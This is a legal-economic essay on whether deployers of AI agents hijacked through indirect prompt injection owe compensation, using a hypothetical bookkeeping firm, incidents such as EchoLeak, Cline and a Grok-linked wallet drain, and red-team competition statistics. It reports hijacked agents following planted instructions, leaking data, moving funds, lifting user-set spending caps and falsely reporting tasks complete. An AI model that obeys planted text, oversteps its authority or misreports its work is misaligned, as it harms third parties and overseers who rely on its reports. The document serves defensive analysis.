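# Strict and fault-based liability for deployers of hijacked AI agents

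## How AI agents are hijacked and who can be made to pay

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, web browsers or payment systems. Much of what an agent reads comes from outsiders, who can plant text that the agent follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A hijacked agent carries out an attacker's instructions, and may leak data or move money belonging to people who never dealt with the attacker. The legal question is whether the organisation that put the agent to work (the deployer) has to compensate them. Under fault-based liability the deployer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays even if it took care.

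Courts have yet to rule on the matter. In 2026 the Solicitors Journal reviewed common-law decisions on software and AI and found none directly on point for agents. Two groups of lawyers addressed the wider question of harm caused by AI that year. In Singapore, a working group convened by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, discussed it in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Both groups expected existing contract and negligence law to handle many cases, but neither focused mainly on hijacking. The Singapore group worked through a hypothetical agent that breaks into a cloud provider's servers with no attacker involved, and the English statement concerns non-deliberate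 harm.

### How a planted line becomes an action

When a chatbot drafts an email, a person decides whether to send it, but an agent can act without waiting for that decision. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking with no further human input. An agent's tools determine what it can do, including the damage it can cause if someone hijacks it.

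In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters here, the attacker needs no access to the system and instead writes something that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. Emails, web pages, shared documents and the output of other software can all carry such text, often where no person would notice it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) surveyed real web pages and reported that about 70% of the planted instructions it found were in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display.

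The model may not ignore these instructions because it has no guaranteed way to treat them only as data. SQL injection, the comparison in David C's title, is an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats whatever the visitor types as data and never as a command. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how a language model system instead joins trusted instructions and outside material into a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text), all of which the same layers of the model process. The model then predicts the next token from everything that came before.

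Developers use labels and separators to mark where each piece of text came from. These help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they are not a hard security boundary. One explanation, from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), is that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label, so they treat outside text that sounds like the user as if it had the user's authority.

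Training and filtering lower the odds of a hijacking, and attack success rates in tests range from almost nothing to well over half, depending on the model and the attack. No one has brought them to zero for every model and attack. David C thinks it quite possible that no one ever will, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Much of the legal argument depends on this, because some hijackings will befall firms that took every precaution a court could ask of them, and strict and fault-based liability assign that loss to different parties. If reasonable precautions always worked, the two rules would lead to nearly the same result.

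*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, since a document may contain a planted instruction that the model never follows. A claimant who finds such an instruction in the deployer's records has therefore shown an attempted hijacking, but must still connect it to what the agent did.

### The bookkeeping firm

Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs an agent over its clients' mailboxes and accounts. The agent reads and pays incoming invoices, and it can open payroll records because the firm also handles payroll. An attacker plants a line in an invoice from one client's supplier. A bookkeeper tells the agent to process the day's invoices. When the agent reads the planted line, it emails the client's payroll records to the attacker and sends the supplier's payment to an account the attacker controls.

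The client has lost the money and its supplier is still unpaid, but the client can sue the firm if it broke a promise in their contract. The client's employees, whose pay and bank details a stranger now has, have no contract with the firm. IMDA's working group noted that, under the doctrine of privity, people outside a contract generally cannot enforce its protections. The employees must therefore rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

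Security agencies treat the hijacking of AI agents as a realistic threat. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, includes a scenario about a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and through it gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

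The table below lists who is involved in the bookkeeping case. It follows IMDA's list of actors, but combines companies that make models and companies that build agent products on them under "developer". One company may fill several roles.

| Role | In the bookkeeping case | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whoever planted the line | The planted text and the receiving account |
| Developer | The maker of the model or of the agent product | Training, built-in safeguards, testing, warnings about known limits |
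| Tool provider | Suppliers of the email and payment connections | How the tools work, access controls, rate limits |
| Deployer | The bookkeeping firm | Which tasks, mailboxes and accounts the agent gets, and who checks its work |
| User | The bookkeeper who gives the agent its task | Instructions, and approval where the system asks for it |
| Victim | The client and its employees | For the client, the choice of bookkeeper; for the employees, almost nothing |

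### Two defendants who drop out

The attacker is legally the easiest defendant to hold liable, because they took the data and money on purpose, but recovering compensation from them is difficult in practice. A claimant must identify the attacker, find a court with jurisdiction over them, and locate assets to collect. The attacker never logged in to the firm's systems and may live anywhere. The hijacked agent acted under its own trusted identity, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. By the time anyone notices, the attacker may have moved the money. Even if the police identify the attacker, they may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards.

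The AI system cannot be sued, because only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe a duty or be a defendant. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observed in *Agentic AI Part II* that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. The English taskforce also took the position that AI systems lack legal personality, and according to the Solicitors Journal, courts across the common-law world look to the people and companies behind the software. This could change. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. But legal personality would do little to help the employees unless the system also had money or insurance.

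That leaves the developer, the tool provider, the user and the deployer. The user, here the bookkeeper who typed the instruction, probably can't afford to cover a payroll leak. The developer and the tool provider may bear some responsibility, and a deployer that has paid a victim can try to recover a share from them through a claim for contribution. But the deployer is the firm that decided to run an agent over other people's accounts, and it is the easiest party for victims to find.

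### Four rules for making the firm pay

*Negligence* is the main form of fault-based liability. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. The firm could dispute whether it owed a duty to its client's employees, how many safeguards were reasonable, and whether the attacker's crime breaks the causal link between the firm's lapse and the loss. Pleading that nobody could have predicted this particular trick may not be enough, because, as IMDA's group pointed out, the law generally requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact manner in which it came about. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, a barrister's summary of the English statement, Mandagere (2026) expects courts to consult industry guidance and expert evidence on the standard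 of care, and to examine how the defendant chose and tested the system and whether it was reasonable to use AI for the task at all.

*Vicarious liability* makes one person liable for a wrong that another person committed, typically an employer for an employee's wrong in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), Lord Sumption called this the "only true exception" at common law to the principle that liability in tort depends on a defendant's own breach of duty. The wrongdoer must be a legal person, so on the English taskforce's analysis a firm cannot be vicariously liable for the acts of its AI agent. But if a bookkeeper carelessly switched off the approval step for new payees, the firm would be vicariously liable even if its procedures were sound.

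A party with a *non-delegable duty* may hand a task to someone else but remains responsible for seeing that it is done with care. Lord Sumption described the duty as going beyond being careful, "to procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others". English law recognises such duties in two broad groups of cases: some unusually hazardous operations, and certain relationships in which the defendant has taken on the protection of the claimant, as a hospital does with a patient. The taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final statement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it concluded that a party owing such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the party was bound to prevent, even if the decision to use AI was not negligent. Mandagere repeats the statement's example of a hospital trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic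 tool and cannot escape liability to the patient by blaming a defect in the tool. It is far less clear whether a bookkeeper owes a comparable duty to its client, let alone to the client's staff.

Under *strict liability*, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The claimant must still prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, and each rule has its own further requirements. Product liability requires a defect. *Rylands v Fletcher*, the nineteenth-century case of a reservoir that flooded a neighbouring mine, requires the escape of something dangerous that the defendant had brought onto its land. IMDA's group disagreed over whether to extend strict liability to AI agents. Supporters wanted to spare victims the cost of tracing a fault through training, system design and deployment. Opponents objected that harm from agents can spread without any clear limit,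 and that the rule would treat companies that had invested in safeguards the same as those that had not. The second objection holds only after an accident has happened, since a company whose safeguards work will have fewer accidents to pay for.

A firm pays under negligence only if it was careless, and under strict liability even if it was not. Vicarious liability lies between the two, because the firm's own care is no defence but the claimant must still prove that an employee did wrong. Non-delegable duty traditionally lies there too, since it makes whoever holds the duty answer for a contractor's carelessness. But software cannot be careless in the legal sense, and on the taskforce's reading, the duty comes close to strict liability when the work goes to software. All three rules other than negligence can make a deployer liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

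### What the firm can do beforehand

A liability rule also affects what the firm does before any invoice arrives, and there it has three things to decide.

The first is how much to spend on injection defences, which make the agent less likely to follow planted text. These include filters that look for malicious instructions, better-trained models and methods of marking outside material as data. David C advises buyers to distrust any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection altogether. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks played on human staff, so a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

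The second is monitoring, which is meant to catch early any attacks that get through. The firm would log what the agent reads and does, and have someone check when a payroll file goes to an unfamiliar address or a supplier's bank details change. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed actions may give warning. But an agent can finish a transfer before anyone reads the alert.

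The third is the agent's authority, meaning which accounts it can reach, how much it can pay, and what needs a person's approval. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who may issue refunds, whose employer assumes that some customers will lie and so caps the refunds. A stricter rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an agent processing material from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, the bookkeeping agent could not have opened the payroll records or redirected a payment while working on the supplier's invoice, so the planted line would have achieved nothing even though the agent followed it. The rule is less convenient, because a person would have to do more of the work that the firm bought the agent to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further,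 advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Payroll and payments hardly qualify, so a firm that took the advice literally would not run this agent.

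## EchoLeak and attack competitions: how well injection defences work

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee of a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot and take the company's confidential data. The employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot is the AI assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, Teams and its other office software, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

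*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes what an attacker could have reached through Copilot, which had access to the employee's mail and to any file the employee could open. The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, such as a request to summarise recent messages. Copilot then retrieved the email along with the company's material, followed the instructions in it, and passed internal information to a server the attacker controlled. The employee would have noticed a broken image at most. Microsoft had filters for injected instructions and outgoing links, and a list of approved web addresses, but Aim Security got past all of them.

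Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was real-world only in the sense that it worked against a product on sale, since Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

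A business using Copilot could not have repaired the flaw, because the software ran on Microsoft's servers. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record classes it as an "exclusively hosted service". Aim Security told Microsoft in January, Microsoft deployed the full fix in May with nothing for customers to install, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. For about four months, even the most careful customers had a flaw they could not have known about. They did control how much an attacker could reach, because they decided which employees had Copilot and which files those employees could open.

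Microsoft's changes reportedly also let customers stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Reddy and Gujral point out that this makes the assistant less useful, since it may ignore relevant information. The option would be worthless to the bookkeeping firm, because invoices come from outside.

### Losses in 2026

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents by August 2026. Few losses have been well documented so far. The fullest record concerns Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. Much of that record comes from *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, the security researcher who reported the flaw.

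On 21 December 2025 Cline set an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, where Cline develops its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. A researcher privately warned Cline of a flaw in this setup on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without getting a substantive answer, and published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and replaced the credentials an attacker might have stolen, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one working. The next day someone wrote to the researcher claiming to hold valid credentials. The researcher told Cline, which answered that it had revoked them all. On 17 February an unknown person used the surviving credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who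 downloaded it.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked, so the harm seems to have been slight. It is also uncertain whether the thief got in by hijacking the agent. LWN treats this as established, but adnanthekhan calls it only "the most obvious path".

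Even so, a claimant in negligence would have plenty of evidence of fault. Cline let an agent that read strangers' messages run commands, left warnings unanswered for more than five weeks, and then failed to check that it had revoked the right credential. The researcher's main recommendation was to restrict the agent to reading files and a few GitHub functions. This would have removed little that the agent needed, since sorting reports requires not much more. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable". If this was a hijacking, it was preventable, and fault-based liability might well have applied. A customer harmed through EchoLeak would have found it much harder to say what the deployer did wrong.

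The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a May 2026 case that involved more money. An attacker manipulated two agents, xAI's chatbot Grok and a cryptocurrency agent called Bankrbot, into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet that the Bankr service had set up automatically for Grok. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the funds have been returned and that, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. If the rest led to a lawsuit, the parties would probably argue first about who the deployer was, because xAI ran the chatbot but Bankr had connected it to the wallet.

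### How often attacks succeed

Incidents cannot be used to work out how often a well-defended agent fails, because nobody knows how many attacks were unsuccessful. The organisers of public hacking competitions record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, held the largest of these competitions from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 settings, including finance, healthcare and customer support. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

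The researchers also calculated success rates per user session. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. The bookkeeping firm's agent disclosed confidential information and took forbidden actions. Planted text led the tested agents to make such disclosures in 29.8% of sessions and to take such actions in 36.8%.

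Participants repeatedly got every model to commit every kind of misbehaviour they targeted. When Zou and colleagues reran the strongest attacks, a single try produced between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. Ten tries produced nearly all of them in most models. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so a deployer could not expect an upgrade to solve the problem by itself.

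Gray Swan and its partners later ran a competition on 13 newer models, using only attacks planted in text the agent would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no hint of it in its final answer to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. These rates and the 27.1% from the earlier competition do not measure a trend, because the two competitions used different scenarios, counted attempts differently and set different conditions for success.

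A low success rate per attempt protects a firm less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again and sending more emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 8.5% an attacker has better than even odds of succeeding by the eighth attempt, and at 0.5% by the 139th.

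Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one email will probably stop a copy of it, but an attacker who learns from failure may do better each time. In the later competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants were not running out of ideas. But unlike a criminal writing to a bookkeeping firm, they could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often hijackings occur in practice.

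*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to everyday use. Six agents had email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them and trying to make them misbehave. The paper reports eleven case studies but no success rates. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. They also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge an email. A careful deployer would have restricted the agents' tools, but the study did not, so it is better evidence of what a hijacked agent can do than of what a cautious firm should expect.

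Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells agent software, conceded to Constantin that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (*Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, 2026).

### What each protection changes

Protections against injection differ in what they change, and in who is able to put them in place.

| Protection | What it changes | Who can put it in place |
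|---|---|---|
| Model training | The chance that planted text hijacks the agent | The developer; a deployer can only choose among models |
| Injection filters | The same chance | The developer; a deployer can add its own if the product allows |
| Monitoring and alerts | How long a hijacking lasts | The deployer for its own systems, the developer for agents it hosts |
| Permissions, spending caps and approvals | How much damage a hijacked agent can do | The deployer, within the settings the product offers |
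| Separating data from commands | Which actions planted text can set off | Whoever builds the agent, usually the developer |

A deployer cannot retrain a model, but its choice of model may matter more than any filter it could add. In the later competition, attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the most resistant one. A small firm with no security staff could use that result to choose a model, provided it knew about the test. It should be wary of perfect scores, however. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten some defences for which no successful attacks had been reported.

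Monitoring is useful only if somebody responds to it. The unauthorised Cline release went out at 3:26 in the morning, Pacific time. An automated system at the security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes later, according to reports collected by the AI Incident Database. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours after it appeared. If the bookkeeping firm responded to an alert, it could not recover payroll records that had already reached the attacker, but it could stop a second batch from leaving or ask its bank to hold the payment.

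Limits on an agent's authority are reliable only if the agent cannot change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten frontier models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps. A bookkeeping firm would do better to have its bank enforce a spending cap than to write it into the agent's instructions.

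Permissions can also extend further than the deployer realises. At Cline, the credentials for publishing overnight test versions could also be used to publish the finished product. Amazon's platform for business agents had a similar weakness in its default settings. Researchers at Zenity Labs showed that an attacker who hijacked one publicly accessible agent could compromise every other agent on the platform in the same customer account and region, as ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports. Customers could in principle have narrowed those permissions, but Amazon had set the defaults, and many deployers would leave them unchanged.

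The most ambitious limits are built into the agent's design. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The other reads the outside material and extracts the values the program needs, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against security rules before allowing it.

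Suppose the bookkeeping firm used such a system. It would turn the bookkeeper's request to process the day's invoices into a program that reads each invoice and pays it. The planted line could not add a step that emails the payroll records, because the model that writes the program does not receive the invoice. But the line might still cause the model that reads the invoices to return the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's. To prevent that, the firm would need a rule such as paying only into accounts already on file. CaMeL therefore moves some of the work to whoever writes the rules, and a firm with careless rules could still lose the money.

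This protection is one of the few whose effect on an agent's usefulness researchers have measured. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in areas such as email and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A firm would have to do some extra work by hand. The burden is modest if each failure leaves a bookkeeper one invoice to process, but larger if the agent handles thousands of invoices. There is no comparable figure for human approvals. The work they add depends on how often the agent has to stop and ask, and people who approve hundreds of routine payments may stop reading them.

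### What a court could see afterwards

After a hijacking, a court could most easily establish how the deployer had set up the agent. Documents would normally show which model the deployer chose, what tools and accounts the agent had, which actions needed approval and what warnings the deployer had received. In the Cline case, an outsider reconstructed much of this from public code and emails, including the day the company switched the agent on.

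Proving what the agent did, and why, may be much harder. A hijacked agent's own account of events is poor evidence. Several agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised model may invent plausible explanations for what it did. Most agent products log the tools the agent used, but the log can be so long and complex that people find it very hard to spot the hijacking. An expert with months to prepare for trial would do better than a bookkeeper checking the log at the end of the day, so a court should be careful about concluding that the firm ought to have noticed whatever the expert later found.

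Even a complete search of the deployer's records would sometimes miss a leak. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected a ChatGPT research agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. Stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the leak might therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's own security records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

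The cause of an attack can remain disputed even when a large company investigates its own systems. Attackers exploited what Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) calls "an AI-assisted account recovery system" for Instagram. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reported that the breach began on 17 April 2026, that Meta discovered it on 31 May, and that hackers had tricked the company's support chatbot. But Meta said that the tool had worked as intended and that separate code had failed to carry out a check because of a bug, according to SecurityWeek. If Meta is right, this was an ordinary software failure and not an injection.

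Meta could not say exactly how many people the attackers had harmed either. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected, but Meta acknowledged that some of the accounts in its count may have been opened by their rightful owners. Meta at least held the records for both the support tool and the accounts. If the bookkeeping firm rents its agent from a developer, the client's employees may need logs from that developer, a company they have never dealt with. The developer might have to pay part of the damages if the logs show a fault in its product.

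## A tricked bookkeeping agent: what a deployer spends under each rule

The bookkeeping firm must choose its defences before it knows whether anyone will attack, and its choice depends partly on who would pay for a hijacking. Economists usually use a model from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) to compare how liability rules affect such choices. Shavell takes what people gain from an activity and subtracts the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them. If the activity does not change, the aim is to minimise the sum of precaution costs and expected harm.

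Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), uses *x* for what a firm spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) for the chance of an accident at that spending, and *h* for the harm. The best *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. It usually leaves some risk, because beyond a certain point another dollar of precautions prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

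In the simplest version of the model, courts make no mistakes, lawsuits cost nothing and the firm can pay whatever it owes. In practice, a small bookkeeper without insurance may not be able to pay in full.

### Three levels of defence

Nobody has measured the yearly chance that an attacker will hijack a bookkeeping agent, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the agent has wide authority over clients' money and records, and a hijacking costs outsiders $2 million. Without added defences, the chance of this loss is 10% a year. An injection filter costs $30,000 a year and halves that chance. Adding monitoring that stops some hijackings in time raises the total cost to $80,000 a year and lowers the chance to 2%. Alternatively, the firm can cap the agent's payments, which limits the loss to $200,000.

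| Authority | Added defences | Cost of defences | Yearly chance | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | None | $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Wide | Filter | $30,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Wide | Filter and monitoring | $80,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Capped | None | $0 | 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Capped | Filter | $30,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Capped | Filter and monitoring | $80,000 | 2% | $4,000 | $84,000 |

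With wide authority, the best choice is both the filter and monitoring. Under strict liability the firm pays for the defences and for any harm, so its own expected costs are the totals in the table, and it picks the $120,000 option.

Under negligence, suppose the court correctly treats the filter and monitoring together as reasonable care. A firm that has both spends $80,000 and owes victims nothing. If it bought only the filter, it would be liable for any hijacking, and its expected costs would be $130,000. It therefore buys both, as it would under strict liability. In his survey, Shavell credits Brown's 1973 work with the general result that either rule can induce the right level of care.

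The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $40,000 of expected harm. A 2% yearly chance means one $2 million hijacking every 50 years on average. The firm bears that loss under strict liability, while the client and its employees bear it under negligence. If the court sets the right standard of care and every firm meets it, no victim recovers anything in negligence. This does not count against negligence in Shavell's 1980 model, because the model measures total gains and losses, not how people share them.

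### How much authority to give the agent

So far the firm has chosen only its care level, meaning how much to spend on precautions for a given use of the agent. It can also limit the agent's authority, for example by capping payments. In the table, added defences cost more than the harm they prevent once payments are capped, so the lowest total is $20,000, with no filter and no monitoring.

But the cap is inconvenient, because staff have to make the larger payments themselves. Suppose wide authority is worth an extra $90,000 a year to the firm. It also raises the lowest achievable total cost by $100,000, from $20,000 to $120,000, so the firm ought to keep the cap.

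Under strict liability, the firm keeps the agent capped, because wide authority would gain it $90,000 a year but add $100,000 in costs, made up of $80,000 for the filter and monitoring and $20,000 in extra expected harm. Under negligence, the firm gives the agent wide authority. The capped agent would cost it nothing, since reasonable care requires no added defences and victims bear the $20,000 of expected harm. Wide authority costs it only the $80,000 for defences, which is less than the $90,000 it gains. Compared with capping the agent, this doubles the expected harm to victims to $40,000 and leaves society $10,000 a year worse off.

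With these figures, the rules lead to different choices only if wide authority is worth between $80,000 and $100,000 to the firm. The range is much wider if defences work less well. If monitoring reduced the chance of a hijacking only to 4%, it would no longer be worth buying, and reasonable care would mean the filter alone. A firm liable only for negligence would then choose wide authority whenever it was worth more than $30,000, while a strictly liable firm would do so only above $110,000. Weak defences make reasonable care cheap and leave victims to bear more harm, so the case for strict liability is stronger if prompt injection remains hard to prevent.

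The figures probably understate the value of the cap, because they give capped and uncapped agents the same chance of being hijacked. An attacker who can choose between targets will prefer the one that can send more money.

Shavell called the amount of an activity, as opposed to the care people take with it, its activity level. In his example, a driver who meets the standard of care will not be liable to pedestrians, and so has no reason to count the risk to them when deciding whether to make another trip. If *z* is the number of trips and *b*(*z*) the benefit from them, the socially best number of trips maximises *b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*). Under negligence a careful driver maximises *b*(*z*) − *zx*, which leaves out the harm, and drives too much. Businesses' prices leave out the harm in the same way. The bookkeeping firm's fees would have to cover $80,000 of defences but not the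 $40,000 of remaining harm, so clients would buy too much of the service.

Shavell's argument applies to a payment cap even though a cap, unlike a number of trips, changes the size of the loss and not how often the agent runs. He points out that activity level matters only because courts leave it out of the standard of care, and that people will choose badly on anything else courts leave out. One of his examples is research into safer technology. Under negligence, a company may invest too little in finding better defences if courts ask only whether it used the existing ones.

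Courts leave activity levels out of the negligence inquiry because they would struggle to judge them. According to *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, a court will ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the driver's mileage was worth the risk. To decide whether the bookkeeping firm should have capped its agent, a court would need to know what wide authority was worth to the firm. Granting wide authority was a mistake at $90,000 but would have been justified at $110,000. The firm knows its own staffing costs, but once it is sued it has a strong reason to exaggerate the benefit.

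Some decisions about authority are much easier to judge, such as letting Cline's report-sorting agent run commands. A court could well find it careless to let an agent open payroll records while processing a supplier's invoice. Shavell expected courts to take activity into account where they could easily tell what was right. Courts are likely to treat access that an agent does not need as a failure of care, but they are unlikely to decide often how much useful authority is too much.

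English courts may go further if, as Mandagere expects, they ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A court that did this well would find the firm negligent for choosing wide authority. The firm would then face the full $120,000 and keep the cap, as it would under strict liability.

A court that cannot directly judge how much authority a firm gives its agent could demand more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, to make wide authority less attractive. Shavell showed that this is the best standard available when negligence cannot control the activity itself. If reasonable care cost $95,000 a year, the bookkeeping firm would give up wide authority worth $90,000 rather than spend the money. But a firm that gained $150,000 from wide authority would keep it and pay for the extra precautions, even if they prevented very little harm.

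### When the court gets the standard wrong

A court can also misjudge precautions. American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the Hand formula, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Adding monitoring to the filter costs $50,000 and prevents $60,000 of expected harm, so the firm would be negligent if it omitted the monitoring.

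The court could easily reach the opposite conclusion. If monitoring reduced the chance of a hijacking to 2.5% instead of 2%, its benefit would only equal its cost. The hacking competitions cannot settle which figure is right, because a firm's yearly risk also depends on how many attackers target it. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that internal risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses the formula needs. That would help victims if the firm had written one, but a firm that expects to see its estimates in court may prefer not to make them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) raises a similar concern that the threat of liability may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

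Suppose the court accepts the filter alone as reasonable care, perhaps because experts testify that most bookkeepers have nothing more. A firm that foresees this will spend $30,000 and stop. Victims bear $100,000 of expected harm, and the total cost rises from $120,000 to $130,000. The court's mistake also means that an agent with wide authority costs the firm only $30,000 more than a capped one, so the firm will choose wide authority whenever the benefit exceeds $30,000, even though it costs society $100,000 or more.

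Too high a standard does less damage, because the firm can ignore it. The firm would never spend more than $120,000 to avoid liability, since for that amount it could buy the filter and monitoring and pay for the remaining harm. If the court required human checks that brought the cost of defences to $115,000, the firm would comply, even if the checks prevented little. If the required defences cost $150,000, it would accept being negligent and buy only the filter and monitoring, as it would under strict liability.

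In practice, the firm may not know how much care a court will require. Shavell's survey shows that this uncertainty can lead firms to take too much care, because a little extra spending may save them from a finding of negligence and the whole $2 million bill. For example, the firm might buy a second filter that adds almost no protection but could help convince a judge that it was careful enough.

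Under strict liability, the court only has to decide what caused the harm and how large it was, without setting a standard of care. The firm may misjudge its risk too, but it has more information than the court and pays for its own errors.

### Arguments for negligence

One argument for negligence is that victims can sometimes prevent harm themselves. The client could tell its own bank to hold payments to new accounts, but would have less reason to do so if the firm had to refund every loss. Strict liability can still induce both sides to take proper care if it includes a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims. But Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and losses can also make both sides choose the right activity level, because each would have to bear the entire loss, which is impossible.

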